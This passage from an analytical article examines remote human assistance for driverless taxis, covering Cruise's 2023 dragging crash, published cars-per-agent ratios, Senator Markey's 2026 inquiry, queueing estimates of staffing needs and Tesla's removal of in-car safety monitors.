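The New York Times described workers intervening, whereas Vogt described cars requesting help. Requests could be much more frequent than interventions. Suppose a car requests a session every 4.5 miles, half the sessions end before a person looks, and in four-fifths of the rest the agent's answer doesn't change what the car does. Workers would then intervene only once every 45 miles. The fractions in this example are invented because Cruise gave only the request rate.

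It can also be hard to decide what counts as an intervention. Vogt said that many sessions were quick confirmations that it was OK for the car to proceed. A confirmation changes what the car does only if the car would otherwise have waited. A Slashdot reader wondered whether remote agents would get used to clicking "Allow" and stop paying attention, as users of AI agents do when they develop approval fatigue.

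In 2026 Senator Markey asked companies for both their request rates and their intervention rates. Waymo replied that the number of requests was not material to understanding its system's performance, because the car resolves most of them itself. That is a fair objection to using the request rate alone, but it is also a good reason to publish the intervention rate too. Waymo withheld both rates as trade secrets, though it said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time.

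Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, thought that Cruise had overstated its cars' autonomy. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, he compared the company to the blood-testing firm that deceived its investors about what its machines could do. He doubted that a service needing people so often could make a profit. But he acknowledged that nobody outside the company yet knew what the figures referred to, and that Cruise might have been "super careful" about minor things. He wanted to know what the remote staff were doing and how the cars would manage without them.

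Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars on the blog 4brad, was much less worried. In *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* (2023), he argued that requests for remote assistance a few times an hour were not about safety and did not hurt commercial viability.

Templeton seems to be right about cost. At the $30 hourly wage from the earlier example, one agent for every 15 to 20 cars costs $1.50 to $2 per car per hour. dshr concluded the opposite, that remote drivers would cost more than the drivers they replaced, by treating all 1.5 workers per car as remote drivers on an Uber driver's pay. At Cruise's ratio, wages for 400 cars running day and night would be $5 million to $7 million a year. General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, so remote assistance would have been at most about 0.3% of the total.

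Marcus's question about what the cars would do without help is harder to answer. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes the spokesperson as saying that agents gave the car "wayfinding intel" but did not control it, and that cars often started a session before they were certain to need help. Cruise's figures do not suggest that people in Scottsdale were secretly driving the cars, and without agents many cars might only have got stuck more often. But people who heard "driverless" would not have expected a car to request attention every four or five miles, and they had no way of knowing until journalists reported the figure.

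A low request rate would not have shown that the cars were safer, either, because a worse car that drives into trouble without requesting help may have a lower rate than a cautious one that requests help it doesn't need.

Vogt wrote that there was not "a huge cost benefit" in reducing the help further, given how useful it was to have people review some situations. Asked on another occasion whether Cruise could ever do without remote human oversight, he answered "Why?", according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part…*. His view suggests that a better product does not always increase the pressure to remove its supervisor, because once one person covers 15 or 20 cars, removing that person saves little per car. A company can still save money by giving each agent more cars, and Vogt expected a larger fleet to need fewer agents per car.

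### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on a Monday, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco against the signal, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise later filed reports from two investigations with the Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car.

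Exponent found that the woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her at about 18.6 mph. A human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Just before the impact, only her raised leg was in view of the car's laser sensors, and the software wrongly located her at the side of the car instead of in front. It therefore treated the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over in the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

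The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept this as a stopping place. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one of its wheels was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Luu, a programmer who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, says the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with serious injuries.

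The car alerted the remote staff in Scottsdale and sent them a low-resolution video of the first three seconds after the impact. Mathews reports that the car had already begun to pull over by the time the video appeared on their screens.

Accounts of what the agents saw differ. In a message the next morning, which Luu reproduces, Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved "before RA [remote assistance] connection". But according to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one agent saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two agents only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff, and never managed to interview them. The accounts may be compatible, because the car moved off 1.83 seconds after hitting the woman, and agents could have seen the start of that movement afterwards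 in a video of the first three seconds.

The remote agents had very little time, because the car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. An agent who answered in three seconds would have been too late to stop it from moving off, and would have had less than six seconds to understand a poor video and intervene. More agents would hardly have helped, because the car moved off without waiting for an answer.

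The car's own software probably classified the crash as a minor collision, for which pulling over was the designed response. Exponent attributed the decision to the software, and a remote agent could hardly have watched the video and classified the collision in under two seconds. However, according to Quinn Emanuel, a Cruise manager preparing for a meeting with federal regulators proposed to explain that remote assistance had made the classification.

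The lack of a person in the car probably mattered much more. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Even a distracted safety driver might have felt the impact, though perhaps not in time to prevent all the dragging. The remote agents received an alert but could not make up for the missing driver, because the software had misjudged the collision and acted on its mistake before they could correct it.

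Cruise could have programmed its cars to stay still after any collision until a person had reviewed it. That would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have left more cars blocking the road, which San Francisco officials were already complaining about. Waymo made a choice similar to Cruise's. According to its 2026 letter, its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an operator has confirmed it. Pulling over automatically is safe only if the car correctly identifies what it has hit and where.

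### The loss of the permits and the end of the robotaxi business

By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Its representatives did not mention this in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. They meant the video to show it, but connection problems interrupted playback. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead them. But the firm's independence was limited. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

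California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, the California DMV (2023) cited the car's movement with a pedestrian underneath it and Cruise's failure to disclose that movement. The department said the video it saw had ended when the car first stopped. The order does not mention remote staffing, and the newspaper report about staffing cannot have influenced the decision because it appeared ten days later. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise kept one permit, for testing with a safety driver, so it could continue testing in California if it put the supervisor back in the car.

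Instead, the company grounded its entire US fleet, nearly 1,000 cars according to Michigan Public (2023). Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise laid off almost a quarter of its staff. It paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, Mathews reports, and offered to pay a fine of $112,500. Both sums were tiny beside the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the business, and losing permission to operate cost Cruise far more than compensating the woman.

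General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Remote assistance may have been a small part of the cost of expanding, but based on Cruise's own staffing ratio, it could have accounted for only a small fraction of that saving. The company decided to combine Cruise's engineers with its own and concentrate on driver assistance for private cars, including Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep their eyes on the road. Customers supervise these cars themselves, so General Motors does not have to pay anyone to do it.

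## How many vehicles each remote worker supports, and how often they help

In 2023 Cruise said that each of its remote assistance agents covered 15 to 20 driverless cars. Companies that still run robotaxis now report higher figures. According to Longport, Pony.ai's chief financial officer, Leo Wang, said that the remote assistance ratio and fleet size were the keys to running driverless cars at scale. Wang thinks miles per intervention, a common measure when test cars had safety drivers, no longer means much once the driver is gone.

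A company can use the ratio of vehicles to remote workers to calculate what those workers cost per car. Companies rarely publish how often the workers change what a car does, and nobody can calculate that from the ratio.

### The published ratios

Waymo gave its numbers in a blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026). Pony.ai gives its numbers in earnings calls, such as the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) and the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Two more Pony.ai figures are second-hand. Human Progress quotes one from the newsletter The AV Market Strategist, and the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) reports the other in *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026).

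| Company or rule | Date | Cars per person | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum staffing in China | October 2026 | At most 3 | Remote safety officers | AutocarMax |
| Pony.ai | First-quarter results, 2025 | 20 | Remote operators | Human Progress |
| Pony.ai | November 2025 | 30, expected by year-end | Remote assistants | *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* |
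| Waymo | 17 February 2026 | About 43 | 3,000 cars in the fleet; about 70 agents on duty | Waymo |
| Pony.ai | August 2026 | About 33 | Three people per 100 cars for "daily operations" | *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* |
| Pony.ai | September 2026 | 30 | Remote safety officers | 虎嗅 |

Waymo's figure of 43 cars per agent is an upper limit, because the fleet includes cars that are charging, under repair or parked. The distance the cars drive gives a lower limit. Waymo said they drove over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. At an average speed of 15 to 20 mph, that takes 1,200 to 1,600 moving cars, or 17 to 23 per agent. Including cars that are in service but waiting for a passenger would raise this range somewhat.

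The AV Market Strategist concluded that Waymo was already close to the number of vehicles per remote worker that most Chinese companies were still aiming for. That may be wrong, because if Pony.ai counts only the cars in service, its ratio could be about the same as Waymo's, and neither would be far ahead of what Cruise reported in 2023.

The 70 agents include an Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. About half of Waymo's agents, including everyone on that team, work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. To keep 70 agents on duty around the clock, with each working 40 hours a week, Waymo would need about 290 people.

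In a letter to Senator Markey, Waymo included its ratio of operators to vehicles among the trade secrets it would not disclose. However, the letter also gives the number of agents and the number of cars, so readers can calculate the ratio.

### China's minimum and what Pony.ai reports

In October 2026, AutocarMax reported that China requires at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. Earlier that year, the newsletter The AV Market Strategist had written that the requirement "has since loosened", though the passage cites no new rule. The newsletter attributed the original minimum to road safety and the fear that millions of taxi drivers would lose their jobs.

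Pony.ai's staff numbers suggest that it does not apply the minimum of one officer for every three cars to its whole fleet. It had over 900 robotaxis in November 2025, so that ratio would have required 300 people on duty at once, or about 1,260 employees to cover every hour of the week. According to 潮涌AI's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), Pony.ai ended 2025 with 1,669 employees, of whom only 481 worked in operations. One officer for every 30 cars would have required about 126 employees, well below the number in operations.

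The simpler explanation is that regulators allow exceptions, or that the "remote safety officers" in the rule are different people from the "remote assistants" in Pony.ai's ratio. Pony.ai may instead have used contractors, or kept much of its fleet off the road or supervised by safety drivers.

The August 2026 figure is harder to interpret. An analyst asked Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, how the company was making remote assistance, charging and maintenance more efficient. Lou replied that the company needed only three people for every 100 robotaxis "to keep daily operations running smoothly", and gave the example of cars that find a free charger at the depot and park without help. Earlier in the call, Lou had said the staffing ratio for remote assistance had improved significantly, but gave no number.

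潮涌AI pointed out that Pony.ai has not fully explained whether its three people per 100 cars include remote assistants. At one assistant per 30 cars, remote assistance alone would take 3.3 people per 100 cars. Either each assistant now covers more than 33 cars and the company needs nobody else, or the three are depot staff and the remote assistants are extra. The second seems much more likely, since in Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) Lou also described ground teams who reach a stranded car within minutes.

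### What the ratio is worth to a company

Pony.ai says its newest cars cover their costs in two cities. In Guangzhou, each car brought in 299 yuan a day from 23 orders when the company announced this in November 2025. In Shenzhen, the figure for February 2026 was 338 yuan, also from 23 orders, according to 王's *从无人驾驶到无人运营，Robotaxi开始重算商业账*, though AutocarMax gives 25 orders. The costs in both cities include remote assistance as well as depreciation, charging, repairs, insurance and parking.

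虎嗅 credits the break-even partly to self-driving parts that cost 70% less than the previous generation's, and partly to the rise from 20 to 30 cars per remote worker. The rise in cars per worker can't have contributed much. The broker Shenwan Hongyuan's estimates for Baidu imply that one remote post costs about 230 yuan a day, so going from 20 cars to 30 saves just under 4 yuan per car per day. That cost looks low for a post staffed day and night, but even if it were three times as high, the saving would be less than 12 yuan, or 4% of what a Guangzhou car brings in per day.

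Relaxing the official staffing minimum would be worth far more. Remote labour costs 77 yuan per car per day at three cars per post, and about 8 yuan at 30. At the lower cost, Baidu's sixth-generation car would make about 63 yuan a day instead of losing 6. The broker expects Baidu's seventh-generation car, which is cheaper to build and earns more per kilometre, to make 66 yuan a day. On these estimates, relaxing the staffing rule would raise Baidu's profit per car about as much as introducing the new model.

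Savings per car shrink quickly as each remote worker supports more cars. At the $30 hourly wage used earlier, a remote worker costs $10 per car per hour with three cars, $1 with 30 and 70 cents with 43. A company therefore has a much stronger reason to escape a rule like China's than to remove its last few remote workers. Small savings can still be worth pursuing in a big fleet, since saving 50 cents per car per hour on 3,000 cars that run day and night comes to $13 million a year. At the same wage, Waymo's 70 agents would cost about 88 cents per ride, though staff in the Philippines presumably earn less.

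Remote staff also account for only a small part of these companies' losses. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, according to its results announcement, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). At one post per 30 cars and three times the broker's price, remote assistance for all of them would cost about $0.9 million a quarter. 潮涌AI reports that the company made a gross profit of $7.9 million that quarter and had operating expenses of $76.6 million, much of it for research and expansion into new cities, which the break-even figure per car excludes. Its rival WeRide, which had over 1,800 robotaxis by the end of July, is also still losing money, though its revenue for the quarter rose by 88%, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

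With one post for every three cars, however, the same calculation gives a remote assistance cost of $8.7 million a quarter, more than Pony.ai's gross profit.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often their vehicles started remote assistance sessions, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions led a person to change the vehicle's plan. Those two figures would have given the request rate and the intervention rate. His office reported that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

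Waymo said that disclosing the numbers would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and expansion plans. May Mobility, which runs small driverless fleets for cities and transit agencies, wrote that its rate changed continually and that, without a standard definition, "these numbers aren't comparable and could be misleading". Nuro said that disclosing operational details could create security and privacy risks and reveal trade secrets. Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers and said at the end of its letter that some of the senator's inquiries touched on trade secrets. In *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Gerardo Interiano answered only that the frequency "varies".

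May Mobility has a point about comparability, because the companies use "session" to mean different things. May Mobility's agents can approve a driving choice the vehicle has proposed outside its pre-approved behaviour, which is close to a permission prompt. Waymo's agents may only be checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Motional told the senator that it had no remote assistance operators, only "Remote Vehicle Assistance", whose agents approve the car's plan or suggest another path.

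But a common definition would solve most of this problem. Even without one, a company could publish its own rate each year using a fixed definition, so that outsiders could see whether its cars were becoming less dependent on people. Waymo claims that its requests per mile have fallen, and it could support this without revealing absolute numbers by publishing an index that starts at 100.

Motional came closest to giving a figure for how often its remote workers help. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car get around an unusual stationary obstacle. That share fell to about 6% after the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding things. These percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

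Suppose that in 2022 Motional's cars needed help 100 times over some distance, 90 times for obstacles and 10 times for other reasons. If the number of other cases is still 10 and they now make up 94% of the total, the cars need help fewer than 11 times over the same distance, a drop of almost 90%. But if the total is still 100, obstacle cases have fallen from 90 to 6 and other cases have risen from 10 to 94. Motional's statement is true in both situations. The first is closer to what the company implies and would be a real achievement, but Motional did not give the one additional number needed to establish it.

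Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, which suggests that its intervention rate could be quite low. Publishing a low rate would be good publicity. Waymo may have withheld the rate for the competitive reasons it gave, or because a figure such as "once every 30 miles" sounds bad to people who don't know what the help consists of, as happened to Cruise in 2023.

### Delays, licences and wrong answers

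The companies disclosed more about network delays. One-way delays averaged 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility, 150 at Waymo's American centres, 200 at Nuro and 250 at Waymo's centres in the Philippines. At Motional, signals took 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction. The worst case was half a second at May Mobility and a third of a second at Zoox. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

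Markey's staff treat these differences as a serious risk and cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Using agents in the Philippines adds about 200 milliseconds to a round trip, and Waymo says the whole process, including the agent's time to look and answer, takes seconds. An agent who has to finish with another car first, or who misreads the scene, will usually add far more delay than the network does.

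The inquiry also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate the arrangement, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo replied that it trains its overseas agents in local road rules, tests them for each type of request and retrains them every six months. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guidelines.

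All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Pony.ai's Lou went further and said in the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* that a remote assistant "cannot cause an accident through wrong input". Markey's staff point to a counterexample that the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

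A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist, but it is much less able to check the answer to a question it could not resolve itself. If it requests help because it cannot determine whether a school bus is loading children, the remote agent's answer may be the only evidence it has. Catching this kind of mistake therefore depends on how carefully agents examine each request and how much time they have.

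Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance and said he was preparing a bill to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### What Waymo's figures imply about requests

Waymo's published numbers put some limits on how often its agents help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 agent-hours a week. Waymo's vehicles drive 4 million miles in that time, or about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an agent works.

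The average distance between requests that an agent handles is then

m = 340 × t / (3,600 × u)

where t is the average length of a session in seconds and u is the share of the time that agents are busy. Waymo has published neither. The table gives the distance in miles for some plausible values.

| Average session | Agents busy 20% of the time | Busy 50% | Busy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 14 miles | 6 miles | 3.5 miles |
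| 2 minutes | 57 miles | 23 miles | 14 miles |

The longest distance in the table is 16 times the shortest, although every cell assumes the same cars, agents and miles. Waymo's cars average 10 miles per ride, including miles driven empty. Agents might therefore handle nearly three requests per ride or one request every six rides.

Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds, which suggests sessions as short as those in the top row, or shorter. If its cars requested help as often as Cruise's did, every four to five miles, each agent would receive about 75 requests an hour. At 24 seconds each, those requests would keep the agent busy half the time. Waymo's figures are therefore compatible with its cars requesting help as often as Cruise's did, even though Waymo has 43 cars per agent and Cruise had 15 to 20.

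They are equally consistent with cars that need much less help. The table counts every request that takes up an agent's time, including any that the car resolves before the agent answers. If cars resolve four in five requests this way, agents who handle a request every 6 miles would give advice only once every 28 miles, and interventions would be even rarer.

The AV Market Strategist argued that if 70 agents can cover 3,000 vehicles, the cars must be handling the vast majority of driving situations themselves. That is right, and because one person cannot drive 17 or more cars at once, the figures also rule out the suspicion that Waymo's cars are secretly remote-controlled. But a car that handles 99% of situations without help could still need a person's help on every ride.

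### How many agents a fleet needs

A company that staffs a remote assistance centre has to plan for requests that arrive unpredictably. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, was developed for telephone exchanges and applies here with little change. If a fleet sends λ requests an hour and each takes τ hours to handle, the average number of agents at work is

a = λτ

The company needs more agents than this, because requests sometimes bunch together. If it employs c agents, each is busy a/c of the time, and the remaining c − a are spare capacity. When requests arrive independently, the random variation in the workload grows only with its square root, so the company needs roughly

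c ≈ a + β√a

agents, where β is larger if the company wants fewer requests to wait. A fleet that is 100 times bigger needs 100 times as many agents at work but only about ten times as much spare capacity.

The table applies the standard formula for such queues to three fleets. Each car sends three requests an hour, an agent takes 30 seconds on average to handle one, and the company wants no more than 5% of requests to wait for an agent. The request rate and handling time are invented.

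| Cars in service | Average agents at work | Agents needed | Share of time busy | Cars per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 10 |
| 400 | 10 | 17 | 59% | 24 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 119 | 84% | 34 |

The number of cars per agent more than triples although the cars haven't improved. Roboticists use a simpler rule, called fan-out, for how many robots one person can manage. It divides the time a robot runs alone between requests by the time each request takes, then adds one. Here a car runs alone for 19.5 minutes and then needs half a minute of help, which gives 40 cars. An agent could handle that many only if each request arrived just as the previous one ended. Even the largest fleet in the table has fewer than 40 cars per agent, and the smallest has only a quarter of that number.

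A rising ratio may therefore partly reflect a growing fleet rather than better software. Pony.ai attributed its progress from 20 cars per assistant towards 30 to a system that could recognise more complex situations, but its fleet also grew from about 300 cars to over 900 during 2025. Suppose it needed 15 assistants for 300 cars to keep waiting below 5%. For 900 cars that behaved the same way, it would need 37, so growth alone would raise the ratio from 20 to 24. To reach 30, the company would then have to cut the work each car creates by about a fifth, not the third suggested by comparing 20 with 30. Pony.ai's cars probably did improve, but by less than the change in the ratio suggests.

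A company can also raise its ratio by letting cars wait. With 12 agents instead of 17, the 400-car fleet in the table would have 33 cars per agent, almost as many as a fleet ten times its size. Nearly half of all requests would then have to wait, but the average delay across all requests would still be under seven seconds. A delay of seven seconds hardly matters when a stopped car needs permission to pass a delivery van, but it could matter a great deal when a car has just hit something, as the Cruise crash showed. Waymo sends different types of request to agents with different training, which helps because it can keep more spare capacity for the urgent ones. However, this divides one large pool of agents into several smaller, less efficient ones.

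The easiest way for a company to immediately increase the number of vehicles per remote worker is to have its cars request help less often when they are unsure. Nobody outside the company could distinguish this from better driving.

### When many cars need help at once

The savings from a large pool depend on requests arriving independently, which they often don't. A closed bridge or a heavy storm may lead dozens of cars to request help within a minute, and a power cut can disable traffic lights across a city, as one did in San Francisco in December 2025.

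If groups of b cars request help at the same moment, the random variation in the workload rises by a factor of about √((b + 1)/2). With groups of nine, the factor is 2.2, so the 4,000-car fleet would need about 42 spare agents instead of 19. If the groups grow in proportion to the fleet, as they would when one event affects every car in a city, the variation does too, and the advantage of a large pool disappears.

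If every car in service instead requested help at once, and each request took 30 seconds, the smallest centre in the table, with 4 agents for 40 cars, would clear its queue in 5 minutes. The largest, with 119 agents for 4,000 cars, would take 17 minutes. At Waymo's staffing in February 2026, all 70 agents would need 7 minutes to clear 1,000 simultaneous requests at 30 seconds each, or 29 minutes at two minutes each. Requests from every other city would join the same queue.

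Zoox and Waymo told Senator Markey about some of the ways they keep remote staff from being overloaded. Zoox tracks how busy its agents are in real time and can transfer sessions to another centre, call in more staff or take robotaxis out of service. Waymo forecasts requests by city and time of day, and if one of its four centres fails, its system automatically reassigns the work to the others. These measures work well for a busy Friday night or a fire drill at one centre. But in a sudden city-wide emergency, extra staff may take longer to log in than the cars can safely wait, and taking cars out of service does not help the ones already stuck at a junction.

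A company could keep far more remote workers on duty than it needs on an ordinary day. At $30 an hour, keeping 70 extra workers on duty around the clock would cost Waymo about $18 million a year, and they would have almost nothing to do until it needed them.

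## Tesla removes its safety monitors and Aurora puts an observer back, 2025 and 2026

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat of each car. On 22 January 2026, chief executive Elon Musk announced the first public rides without one. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving programme, said the company was mixing a few cars without monitors into the fleet while the rest kept theirs, as Levin reported in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (2026).

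Tesla removed its safety monitors in Miami in July. By August it seemed to have done the same across Austin. The Next Web reported that riders there had logged 170 trips in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. Tesla had taken about 14 months to do this, compared with Waymo's three years in Arizona.

On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody riding in one can take over the driving.

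### Deadlines and the share price

Musk once said Tesla would have a million robotaxis by 2020. In 2025 he repeatedly promised unsupervised rides before the end of the year, and in July he estimated that half the US population might have access to them by then, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). The first unsupervised rides began three weeks after that deadline, and only in Austin.

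Musk also had a personal stake in expansion. In November 2025, shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion, which includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

After Musk's announcement in January, Tesla's shares rose as much as 4% above the previous day's close. Uber's and Lyft's fell by more than 3% before partly recovering. Tesla was worth over $1 trillion, so a 4% rise added more than $40 billion to its market value. By comparison, removing five monitors on duty for 12 hours a day at $30 an hour would save about $660,000 a year in wages.

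One day's trading is weak evidence of how much investors valued removing the monitors. Tesla's shares often move by 3% or more without such news, and the 4% was a high point during the day, not the closing gain. The fall in Uber and Lyft shares strengthens the evidence slightly, because a general rise in the market would have lifted all three companies. Traders apparently saw Tesla as a greater threat to ride-hailing than before.

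Share prices also respond only to what investors did not already expect. Musk had said in December that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside. If investors had already been 80% sure that public rides would follow, a 4% rise would reflect only the remaining 20% of the rides' value. The rise also doesn't show whether the cars were safe, since investors had no crash record for cars without monitors.

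Even so, the episode suggests a commercial pressure that the wage calculation leaves out. A company whose market value depends on future autonomy can gain from removing a few supervisors long before the savings on wages matter.

### Chase cars and remote driving

At first Tesla moved some of its supervisors to another car. A rider's video showed chase cars following an unmonitored robotaxi, and Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, described the chase cars as carrying the safety monitors. A second car with its own driver costs more than a monitor in the passenger seat, so Tesla cannot have been saving money on those trips. The chase cars may have been a sensible intermediate step, but it is unclear whether anyone in them could stop the robotaxi.

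Hurd also describes a change in the customer version of Tesla's software. It used to hand control to the driver as soon as it met certain errors, but the newer version keeps trying to recover by itself. It recovered this way twice on a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human intervention. Hurd thinks the resulting drop in handovers probably explains Tesla's greater confidence. But a supervisor who no longer gets these handovers may have less warning when a recovery fails.

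Tesla's remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto, California. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, they watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them one. Either the car or a passenger can request help. The staff can suggest a route, restart the system or nudge the car a short distance. As a last resort, they can take direct control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a car from a bad position without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to arrive.

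Waymo has a much narrower tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A remote agent can prompt the car to go forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told the senator it had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla's remote drivers have crashed its cars at least three times. In July 2025, a safety monitor requested help because the car would not move. The remote driver took over, mounted a kerb and struck a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, a third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while moving a car out of a dead-end street in Houston, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

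In each of the first two crashes, the car had two supervisors, a monitor inside and a remote driver, and still hit an obstacle at low speed. The monitor may have had too little time to intervene, or may have assumed that the remote driver could see the obstacle.

Tesla's crash reports leave out every occasion when a remote driver freed a car without hitting anything, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek observes. Because Tesla does not disclose how often its staff intervene, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of remote interventions end in a crash.

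Senator Markey asked companies to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its reply of 26 March 2026, although two such crashes had already happened. The public learned the details in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the narratives in its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

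### Estimating the fleet from outside

Tesla publishes no regular fleet figures, so outsiders rely on Texas registrations and on Robotaxi Tracker, a website that collects ride data from app users and other public information. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, spent the summer of 2026 as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team.

Counting registrations and counting sightings give very different results. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, used both methods in September. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, compared registrations with sightings at the end of November.

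| Date | Vehicles | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 54 | Cars that gave logged rides in Austin without a monitor over two weeks | The Next Web |
| 22 September 2026 | 476 | Robotaxis registered in Texas, including 67 Cybercabs | Lambert |
| 22 September 2026 | 179 | Registered robotaxis seen in the previous 30 days | Lambert |
| 22 September 2026 | 8 | Robotaxis seen carrying riders in Austin in the previous week | Lambert |
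| 29 November 2026 | 1,107 | Cybercabs registered in Texas | Hale |
| 29 November 2026 | 518 | Cybercabs logged by riders | Hale |
| 2 December 2026 | Over 1,300 | Robotaxi Tracker's total for all cities | Kothari |

Registration overstates the number of working cars, since a car can be registered before it carries anyone. Tesla added 285 Cybercabs to the Texas register on 26 November, three days before Hale's article. Excluding that day's additions, riders had seen about 63% of the registered Cybercabs, rather than 47%.

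Sightings have the opposite problem. If a fleet has N cars and each is equally likely to provide any given ride, r logged rides should involve about

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^r)

different cars. With 170 rides, a fleet of 57 gives 54 different cars, which is what riders found in August. The tracker had therefore probably seen most of the cars working in Austin, though it could have missed some if the people who log rides tend to travel in the same areas.

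September's figure of eight is much less informative, because eight or nine logged rides would produce about eight different cars whether the fleet had 57 cars or 500. At least part of the fall probably came from fewer people recording rides. Lambert, who treats the figure as a collapse in the active fleet, also says that Tesla had invited supporters to the Cybercab launch and that fewer ride videos appeared after they left.

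Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than one million on 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo's fleet averaged about 190 miles per car per day in February. At that rate, about 80 cars could have driven the miles Tesla added between those dates. McKanna had counted 54 Tesla cars in Austin and roughly 30 in Dallas and Houston, so the claim is plausible.

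On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, without saying whether these included supervised ones. If all of them were unsupervised, the fleet must have covered nine million miles in 90 days. That would take more than 500 cars from the first day, each driving as many miles a day as a Waymo car, but far fewer seem to have been in service. The total probably includes miles driven with an employee aboard.

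### Crashes with and without a monitor

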